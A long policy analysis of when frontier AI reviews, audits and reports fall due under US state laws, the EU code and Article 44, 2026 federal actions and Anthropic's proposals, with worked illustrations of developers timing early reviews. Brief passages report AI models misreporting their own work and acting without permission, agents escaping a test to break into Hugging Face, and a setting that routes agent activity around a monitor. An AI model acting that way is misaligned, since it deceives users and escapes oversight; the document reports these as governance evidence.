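American state laws on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require audits, reviews and reports at intervals, but none of them makes the use of a model depend on a periodic renewal like that of a nuclear reactor's license. The wording of these rules determines how much choice a developer has over timing.

### Illinois: an annual audit without a date

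Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of its other provisions follow a template that California and New York had already used (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

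The Illinois law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If a company with a frontier model first passed $500 million in revenue during 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

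The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to accidents. The section also covers the reports that accompany new models and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit examines the developer's conduct and does not require the auditor to test a model, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it.

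The developer pays the auditor but cannot tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted versions of all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

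The Act requires developers to "annually retain a third party" to perform the audit, but sets no date for the audit and no deadline for finishing it. "Annually" could mean once in each calendar year, in which case a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years apart. It could also mean within twelve months of the previous hiring, which would make it an interval rule, though the developer would still choose the month.

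The Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency management agency to report on AI safety incidents by 1 January 2029 and by every 1 January after that. This is a calendar rule, but it binds the regulator.

How much a developer gains from choosing the month of its audit depends on the period the auditor examines, which the Act also leaves open. If each audit covers everything since the last one, the auditor will find a lapse in March whether the audit takes place in April or November. If the auditor looks mainly at current practice, the developer can fix problems beforehand. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may settle the matter. The first audit could have especially little to examine, because the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. A developer that hired its auditor that month would have only a few weeks of compliance to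 show.

Only the developer can bring an audit forward. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 72 hours, but the report does not trigger an audit. An early audit gives the developer something to show customers and, if the interval reading is right, restarts the twelve-month period before the next audit. It does not extend any permission to use the model, because audits do not grant permission.

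A developer whose auditor finds serious faults can also keep its models on the market, because the Act sets no pass mark. It must publish the findings, which could help the attorney general sue it for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may well hurt more than the fine.

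From 1 January 2027 Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement like New York's and renew it every year, or sooner if the model changes owner or the details change. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement only describes the company, so a developer gains nothing by timing its renewal.

### California and New York: the developer reviews itself

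California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". New York and Illinois have the same rule. The developer conducts the review itself, so there is no outside reviewer whose assessment it could schedule for a favorable time. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

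All three states also use an event trigger. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

But the developer largely decides what counts as a substantial modification, because the law requires it to explain in its framework how it makes that judgement. An AI developer could therefore avoid triggering a review, whereas German chancellors set off their own trigger, by defining the term so narrowly that few of its updates require a new report. It would have to publish that definition in its framework, which the law then requires it to follow.

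The states differ most over a less prominent duty, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets the other schedule and informs the state in writing, while in New York the developer must request one and the state must agree. The Illinois wording leaves unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule itself or only later updates to it.

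California's version, limited only by the word "reasonable", is close to the traditional British power over election dates. New York's resembles the 2011 Act, under which a prime minister needed other people's consent. A regulator should find it easier to refuse consent than the Labour Party did in 2017, because it does not face voters or want to replace the developer. However, these provisions affect only when a confidential summary arrives.

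### Does New York require an audit?

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the duties that New York's RAISE Act imposes, but MultiState reports that the final version left out third-party audits.

MultiState is right that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require developers to hire an auditor. The Act mentions outside assessors twice. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its release reports must disclose how much those third parties were involved. Neither provision requires an independent check on whether the developer obeyed the law.

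Illinois and New York both punish developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Of the two, only Illinois also punishes failure to have an independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York.

The law's history may explain the confusion. MultiState notes that earlier drafts included third-party audits. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one, effective 1 January 2027. Commentary on an older text could easily describe duties that no longer exist.

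The New York office that administers the Act may still consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. That power probably does not include ordering annual audits, since it concerns what developers report and publish.

### The EU code: an updated report every six months

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice sets out one way to meet the duties, which the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter expected to apply to only about five to 15 companies. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.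 The European Commission's powers to demand information and recall models took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules. A developer that signs must write a model report before releasing a model and give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

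The developer must then provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. For each update, it has to repeat the full assessment, identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, although it may reuse earlier work that is still sound.

Some events require an earlier update. The general test is whether the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The code gives these examples:

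- A condition that the developer had itself listed as fatal to its reasoning has come about.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
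- New findings or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The developer must complete this kind of update within a reasonable time. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update and the full assessment it is based on before making the change available.

"At least every six months" is most naturally read as an interval rule, so an early update moves the next deadline. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and owes an update by 1 September. If it updates the report on 1 June, before adding new tools that day, its next deadline becomes 1 December. Resetting the clock is much less useful to a developer than to a prime minister, though. If bad news arrives in July, the developer must reopen its report, however good the June version was, whereas a government that won an election in June need not face the voters again.

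That protection depends on the developer noticing the bad news, which makes the exceptions to the six-month rule important. There are three.

A developer need not update the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last version, but safeguards can weaken even when the model stays the same. The event trigger covers this only once the developer has grounds to believe it has happened. The code also requires monitoring after release, including free access for outside evaluators, so a developer should learn of many such failures. A compulsory review would include a search for failures that monitoring had missed.

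The second exception applies if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. This may avoid a redundant update, since the new model will need its own report. But the old model can stay on the market, and the six-month duty no longer applies to it once it is not among the developer's most capable. A company that released a stronger model every five months might never owe a six-month update. The code also has no rule for a planned release that is delayed, although the developer could hardly keep relying on the exception for long.

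The third exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. This seems a sensible way to save effort, as long as the first assessment was sound.

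A separate rule requires the developer to assess, every 12 months "starting from their placing of the model on the market", whether its overall safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. It must do so sooner if it has reason to doubt either. The rule could mean a fixed anniversary that an early assessment doesn't move, much as Scotland counts from its last ordinary election. In that case the developer sets the anniversary when it chooses the release date. The rule could also mean a maximum gap that restarts after each assessment.

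Under the code, a developer may continue after the six-month assessment only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, before proceeding, it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. On paper, this is much stricter than Illinois law, which lets a developer carry on after a bad audit. But the developer sets the criteria, applies them and decides what to do. The AI Office receives the report, normally within five business days of an update, but the developer does not need the Office to approve it. If the Office disagrees, the model can stay in use until the Commission uses its enforcement powers.

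### Article 44: certificates that expire

The closest equivalent to scheduled reauthorisation in these laws applies to a different group of products. The AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk" because of what people use them for, and some of these need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products against EU rules. Under *Article 44* of the Act, a certificate lasts for the period stated on it, up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and up to four years for AI put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

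Few of those sensitive uses seem likely to involve certificates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the kinds of system that notified bodies may apply to assess. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones, which identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions.

A general-purpose model does not itself need a certificate, but its developer might need one for a product built on it, such as a tool for recognising emotions. The amended Act makes the AI Office responsible for assessing many such products, though a notified body will carry out the assessments and the developer will pay for them. After a postponement, the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for the other group.

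A provider, the Act's term for the company that supplies the system, may ask for an extension. The notified body can grant it only after a new assessment. Unlike the NRC's current rules, Article 44 sets no earliest date for asking.

The benefit of applying early for an extension depends on when the extension starts. Suppose a four-year certificate runs from March 2028 to March 2032, and the system passes a new assessment in March 2030. The certificate would last until March 2036 if the notified body adds four years to the existing expiry date, but only until March 2034 if the new period starts at once. The phrase "extended for further periods" favours the first reading, which would work like a reactor renewal. The provider would gain no extra time by going early, because an assessment in early 2032 would also extend the certificate to 2036. But the early assessment would leave six years until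 the next deadline, two more than the maximum for a new certificate. Article 44 has no equivalent of the NRC's cap on the total length of a renewed licence, although the notified body could grant a shorter extension.

Unlike a reactor operator, an AI provider that fails an early assessment could lose the years left on its certificate. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The chance to correct the problem and the right of appeal reduce this risk, but a provider with doubts about its system still has a reason not to volunteer for an early assessment.

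The same power works as an event trigger, because a notified body can act before the expiry date even if the provider recently passed a review.

### Which rules decide whether a system stays in use

Among the rules in the table, only those on disclosure statements and certificates make a developer's legal permission depend on a document that expires. Of the two documents, only the certificate requires an examination. That examination covers a particular high-risk product, so a frontier model could stay on the market for years without needing to be examined.

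The EU code falls in between because its assessments can lead to a model's withdrawal, but the developer makes that decision. The other rules that bind developers require them to produce documents, and a regulator who objects to the contents has to start separate proceedings.

| Type of rule | Duty | Who controls the timing | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Illinois agency's yearly report, by each 1 January | The statute | None; binds the regulator |
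| Interval, or once per calendar year | Illinois independent audit | Developer | None; produces a published report |
| Interval, or once per calendar year | Yearly framework review (California, New York, Illinois) | Developer | None; may produce a revised framework |
| Interval | Summaries of internal-use risk, every three months by default | Developer in California; developer with state consent in New York; unclear in Illinois | None; produces a confidential document |
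| Interval | Disclosure statement, yearly in Illinois and every two years in New York | Developer, within the limit | Required for lawful use, but nobody tests the model |
| Interval | EU code's six-month model report | Developer, within the limit | Developer must restrict or withdraw the model if it finds the risks unacceptable |
| Interval, or yearly from release | EU code's framework assessment | Developer, through its release date | None directly; may produce a revised framework |
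| Interval | Article 44 certificate, up to four or five years | Provider asks; notified body decides | Certificate lapses unless the system passes a new assessment |
| Event trigger | State reports on new or substantially modified models | Developer, which also defines "substantially" | None beyond the duty to publish by the time of release |
| Event trigger | State reports of critical safety incidents | The incident, once the developer knows of it | None; produces a report to the state |
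| Event trigger | EU code's early model report update | Developer, once it has grounds for doubt | As for the six-month report; a deliberate change must wait for the update |
| Event trigger | Suspension or withdrawal under Article 44 | Notified body | Certificate can end before its expiry date |

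## Federal review in the United States in 2026 and the proposals to replace it

Under most of the state and European rules, the developer decides when a review happens. In the summer of 2026, the US federal government set the timing for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law on reviewing AI models.

### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days later than the White House had first planned. Officials had worried that the original text would hinder American competitiveness, according to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30. The order was still the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's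 AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the testing, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

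On paper, this let the developer control the timing and decide whether to take part at all. The 30 days were a maximum, so an offer of one week would have met the terms. They were counted back from the day the developer planned to give the model to its other partners, which can be well before public release. The order set no date for reviewing a model again after release.

### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

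On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Such controls usually restrict what companies may send abroad, but in this case the public lost access to both models, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

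OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

Conner argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. Despite the order's disclaimers, the executive now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. The company described its limited launch as part of continuing cooperation, while Conner infers that it complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This seems reasonable, since a company with a free choice would not have needed approval. Still, the evidence comes from two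 companies over less than a month.

People were already using Mythos and Fable when the government acted, so its control extended to released models as well as new ones. Developers could no longer assume that the government would not intervene after a launch.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and who has access to it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

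### A dissolution power without a timetable

The nearest equivalent in election law is the old British power to dissolve Parliament. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer, did not hold the equivalent power, and its position was closer to that of members of a parliament that someone else had dissolved.

The power also worked as a threat, at least on Conner's reading. The Commerce Department could exert pressure without applying export controls to GPT-5.6, just as John Major could put pressure on the Maastricht rebels in 1993 without calling an election.

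A prime minister's power to dissolve parliament was limited by the risk of losing office and by the five-year maximum, which meant everyone knew the latest possible date. The American officials who restrict a model face no comparable risk, and no published rule sets when a developer's model will next be reviewed.

Taking the choice of date away from developers therefore does not prevent opportunistic timing, because the government may have its own reasons to prefer certain dates. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a competitor's because his family has invested in it. He also points to the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February. He offers no proof that either kind of motive lay behind the June action, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the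 test is classified and the framework is secret.

### Anthropic's plan for regular reports

Anthropic published its own plan for federal review two days before the Commerce Department acted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Trump's order to go further and make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for companies that develop models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The duties that involve timing are these:

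- Publish a risk report at least every six months. It would cover every model the company offers to outsiders, and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.
- Certify to a government agency every year that the company has complied with its own safety framework.
- Publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, on releasing a model that is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards.
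- Report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them.
- "Regularly" engage an independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment, to publish a review of the latest risk report.

The six-month duty is an interval rule. If a company publishes a report on 10 January, the next is due by 10 July. If it repairs its safeguards, gets good test results and publishes early, on 10 April, the deadline moves to 10 October. If users then find a way around the repaired safeguards in May, the company need not describe the problem in a risk report until October, three months later than under the July deadline.

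Unlike the EU code, Anthropic's proposal has no rule that makes a company reopen a risk report when it learns of new problems. A company that released a new model might owe a system card, and a theft of the model or an injury caused by loss of control would require an incident report. A gradual weakening of the safeguards on an existing model might require neither. The clock reset therefore benefits a developer more under Anthropic's proposal than under the EU code. Anthropic suggests that reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates, but that would not change who picks the date.

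The annual certification leaves less room for good timing, because the company vouches for its conduct over a whole year.

Anthropic also wants governments to have some way to block or deter dangerous deployments, though it sets out options instead of a single design. In one of them, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The company has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
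2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation. It could restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. A company that missed its six-month deadline would be in violation, but its existing models would normally stay on the market, whereas under scheduled reauthorisation they would have to be withdrawn.

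### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law built on five principles, all summarised in a newsletter, *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model, began using one internally, or released one. Government or licensed outside testers would have the power to block both releases and training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also require a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor, and set thresholds that would stop training or deployment if safety had not kept up with capability.

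Events rather than dates would trigger the risk assessments, and the developer would control those events by deciding when to start training or internal use. Thresholds differ because somebody would have to establish that a company had crossed one. Amodei suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause was warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The government would then control the timing again, but under a statute.

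The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei would set it at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

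Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei describes this as an experiment and may extend the period. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

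A waiting period sets the earliest day on which a company may take a given step. After that, the company can go ahead without having passed any test, unless a separate rule requires one. A review date sets the latest day on which a company can carry on without another review. Under scheduled reauthorisation, the company loses its permission on that date if nobody does anything, whereas under a waiting period it becomes free to proceed.

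Sweden's three-month bar on extraordinary elections is a minimum wait of this kind. It never forces a government to hold an election, but in December 2014 it gave Stefan Löfven time to reach the agreement that made an early election unnecessary. A 60-day wait could similarly give testers time to find problems before a model starts work on its successor.

The developer could still influence when the wait begins. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training. Because the commitment is voluntary, Anthropic decides when training has ended and whether a model advances the frontier.

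Some critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 extra days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because a company can continue its research with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but companies' ability to continue research with deployed models is a serious problem for any rule that restricts only the newest model.

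### Capture, discretion and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, accusing leading companies of wanting rules that will protect them from competitors (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He had argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than an approval regime (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

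Part of Anthropic's reply is that its thresholds exempt small companies. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. But he rejects the idea that liability alone is enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him about liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he calls it vital but thinks it leaves companies with the wrong incentives.

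These replies do not fully resolve the objection. A company that had just crossed the threshold would have to arrange the kind of outside evaluation that Anthropic already has. Anthropic's proposal would also favor developers by letting them choose when to publish their risk reports, but Illinois leaves the date of its audit just as open, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic was serving its own interests.

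Another objection is that a power to block models gives officials too much discretion, and the events of June lend weight to this concern. As safeguards, Anthropic suggests that the agency might be required to seek its remedies in court, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the four listed grounds, never on its own assessment of a model's risk.

Limiting the agency to those grounds would restrain a hostile government, but it would also make the date of the risk report more important, because the fourth ground depends on what the company or its evaluator has found. If safeguards fail in May and neither examines the failure until October, the agency may have no ground to act until then. The framework would leave evaluators largely free to publish concerns, but that would help only if an evaluator were examining the system during those months.

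Anthropic also suggests that in an emergency the agency could impose provisional restrictions, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Conner similarly proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Both proposals put the expiry date on the government's restriction rather than the developer's permission, so a model returns to use if officials fail to justify restricting it.

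Objections about delay led to a shorter review window in Trump's order, and Amodei takes them seriously too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He proposes a law that applies to all of them, so that no company loses ground by waiting. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should wait regardless of what its competitors do.

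A company could plan its launch around a known timetable, which would make some of the delay less disruptive. OpenAI could not do that in June, when it had to replace an open launch with a limited one.

### Who could start a review

None of these proposals would give a frontier model a licence that expires. Anthropic discusses licences for evaluators, and Amodei discusses them for outside testers. Older proposals to license developers need not include an expiry date either. For example, the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 was open-ended.

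The table shows how much control a developer would have over the start of a review.

| Measure or proposal | What starts a review | Can the developer start it? | Effect on the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Developer approaches the government | Yes | None; the order sets no later date |
| Export controls of 12 June | Commerce Department acts | No | No published timetable |
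| Anthropic: risk report | Six months pass, or the developer reports sooner | Yes | Moves to six months after the new report |
| Anthropic: independent evaluation | Developer engages an evaluator "regularly" | Yes | Unclear; no stated interval |
| Anthropic: system card | Release of a more capable or less protected model | Only by releasing one | None |
| Amodei: risk assessment | Training or internal use begins | Only by starting either | None |
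| Amodei: safety thresholds | Capability outruns safety | No, if a federal body decides | None |
| Center for American Progress: temporary restriction | Government acts, subject to review | No | The restriction ends unless renewed |

Only an early risk report would clearly postpone a later deadline. A developer that approached the government early under the June order might learn sooner whether its model was covered, but a favourable answer would not protect the model afterwards. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce against the United States.

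## When a developer can ask for its own review early

A developer can run tests similar to the official ones itself and ask for its review when it likes the results. This is close to holding an election in private first to see who wins. A prime minister cannot do that before calling an election, although she can read the polls.

### What the developer knows first

A developer can see a bad result before a model's planned release, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026. The company launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

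Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers at the company had raised concerns during internal testing. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

OpenAI used this knowledge properly, to hold a model back, but a developer could also use it to pick a review date. Suppose OpenAI had faced a scheduled review that winter, covering whichever version it was selling at the time. By late September, it would have known that its next version did worse on two things a reviewer would probably test. It could have asked for the review immediately, while it was still selling the older version.

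The company also saw the evidence first with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had earlier thought this possible and ran more evaluations before deciding.

Outside testers usually see much less. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these testers have mostly worked through external interfaces, without access to a developer's live internal systems. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, sent someone to spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That person found that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitor. METR said some of the weaknesses its tester found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's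 infrastructure.

In November OpenAI began giving four outside organisations access of this kind, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This should narrow the gap, but a developer's staff also have opinions about the future, which no test of the current model can reveal. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, whether they expect today's techniques to stay reliable for three, six and twelve months. A developer that privately expected trouble within the year could ask for its review before the trouble appeared.

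Developers can also often see changes to the standard coming, because they help write it. Anthropic proposes that a government agency reconsider at least once a year which developers its rules cover, with advice from industry and others. OpenAI says it will work with other leading companies on common standards, with or without government support, and its *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for them on 30 November. A regulator needs this help because few people outside the companies understand the systems as well as they do, but anyone who helps draft next year's test will know roughly what it contains.

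Standards change quickly enough for the timing of a review to matter. OpenAI has called its original safety rules, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Standards can also loosen, and a developer that expected an easier test would want to wait. OpenAI, for example, says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

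A developer can still be wrong about how a review will go, as Theresa May was about the 2017 election. Anthropic's automated tests, for example, failed to detect severe misalignment in one of its models, Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack.

### Good and bad reasons for going early

A developer might want an early review for reasons it would prefer not to give:

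- *Good results now.* Its latest tests went well, and it suspects that luck played a part.
- *A stricter test ahead.* It would pass the present test comfortably and might fail the next one.
- *A rival's accident.* In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the incident shows why the whole industry needs stronger standards. Any other developer could have guessed in July that reviewers would soon look harder at such agents.
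- *A known flaw that is not yet public.* Its staff have found a way around the safeguards, no outsider has noticed, and a repair will take months.

Other reasons are ones a reviewer should welcome:

- *A safety fix.* The developer has rebuilt a weak safeguard and wants someone independent to check it soon.
- *A new use.* A hospital wants to use the model for work that the last review did not cover.
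- *A customer's need for certainty.* A buyer about to sign a two-year contract wants to know that the model will remain lawful for all of it.

A developer can have both kinds of reason at once. For example, it may have repaired a safeguard and also know that a harder test is coming. It will then give the repair as its reason for requesting an early review.

A developer that asks for early review because of a safety fix or a new use needs the reviewer's attention, which it gets even if the expiry date does not change. Among the good reasons, only the customer's need for certainty calls for a later expiry date. Most of the bad reasons are attempts to delay a judgement, which work only if the early review also postpones the expiry date.

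### Illustration 1: a clock reset and a free second try

Suppose a permission lasts 12 months. The developer has a 0.9 chance of passing a review in month 8 but only a 0.6 chance in month 12, when a harder test applies. This example uses invented numbers and makes three assumptions. An early pass starts a new 12-month term. After an early failure, the old permission continues without penalty, and the developer can try again in month 12. Failing in month 8 does not change the chance of passing in month 12.

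If the developer waits, its chance of renewal is 0.6. If it asks in month 8, it passes with a chance of 0.9, and in the remaining one case in ten it still has the scheduled review to fall back on:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

An early pass also lets the developer put off the harder test until month 20. If the early review does not reset the clock, the developer must take the month-12 test whatever happened in month 8, and its chance of passing stays at 0.6. The early review might still help it legitimately, if the reviewer found a fault that the developer could repair in time.

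The table shows a developer's chance of still holding a permission after month 12 if it asks for review early, under four combinations of rules. If it waits, the chance is 0.60 in every case.

| | Early failure costs nothing | Early failure ends the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass starts a new term | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Next review stays in month 12 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The reset makes the larger difference. Asking early raises the developer's chance of renewal by 0.36, of which 0.30 comes from taking the easier test and 0.06 from the second try. But the second try helps a weaker system more. If the harder test already applied in month 8, the chance of passing would be 0.6 on both dates, and asking early would still raise the chance of renewal from 0.6 to 0.84, entirely because the developer would get two attempts.

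The assumption that failures are unrelated is doubtful, since a system that fails in month 8 will often have the same fault in month 12. But the assumption has little effect on the result. Even if a failure in month 8 made a second failure certain, the chance of renewal would be 0.90 instead of 0.96.

A reset also gives the developer time. An early pass in month 8 moves the next deadline from month 12 to month 20, eight months later. If the developer has a 0.9 chance of passing, it gains 7.2 months on average. It will have to take the new test in either case, so the test's difficulty does not affect this gain, provided the developer is as likely to pass in month 20 as in month 12. A developer therefore has a reason to ask early even when it expects no bad news.

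If an early failure carries no penalty, a developer should ask for early review whenever it has any chance of passing, leaving aside fees and publicity. Suppose instead that an early failure ends the permission at once. Measured in months of permission from month 8 onwards, including one further term if the developer passes the harder test, waiting is worth 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2 months. An early pass is worth 12 + 0.6 × 12 = 19.2 months, and an early failure is worth nothing. The developer should therefore ask early only if its chance of passing is above 11.2/19.2, or about 58%. A prime minister considering an early election faces the same sort of threshold. The developer in this illustration is well above it, so the risk of failure would deter doubtful developers but still let confident ones exploit the reset.

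### Illustration 2: rehearsing and picking the moment

The second set of invented numbers concerns a system that ought to fail. Suppose it has a 0.2 chance of passing any one review, because testers can try only some of the possible attacks and may miss the ones that work.

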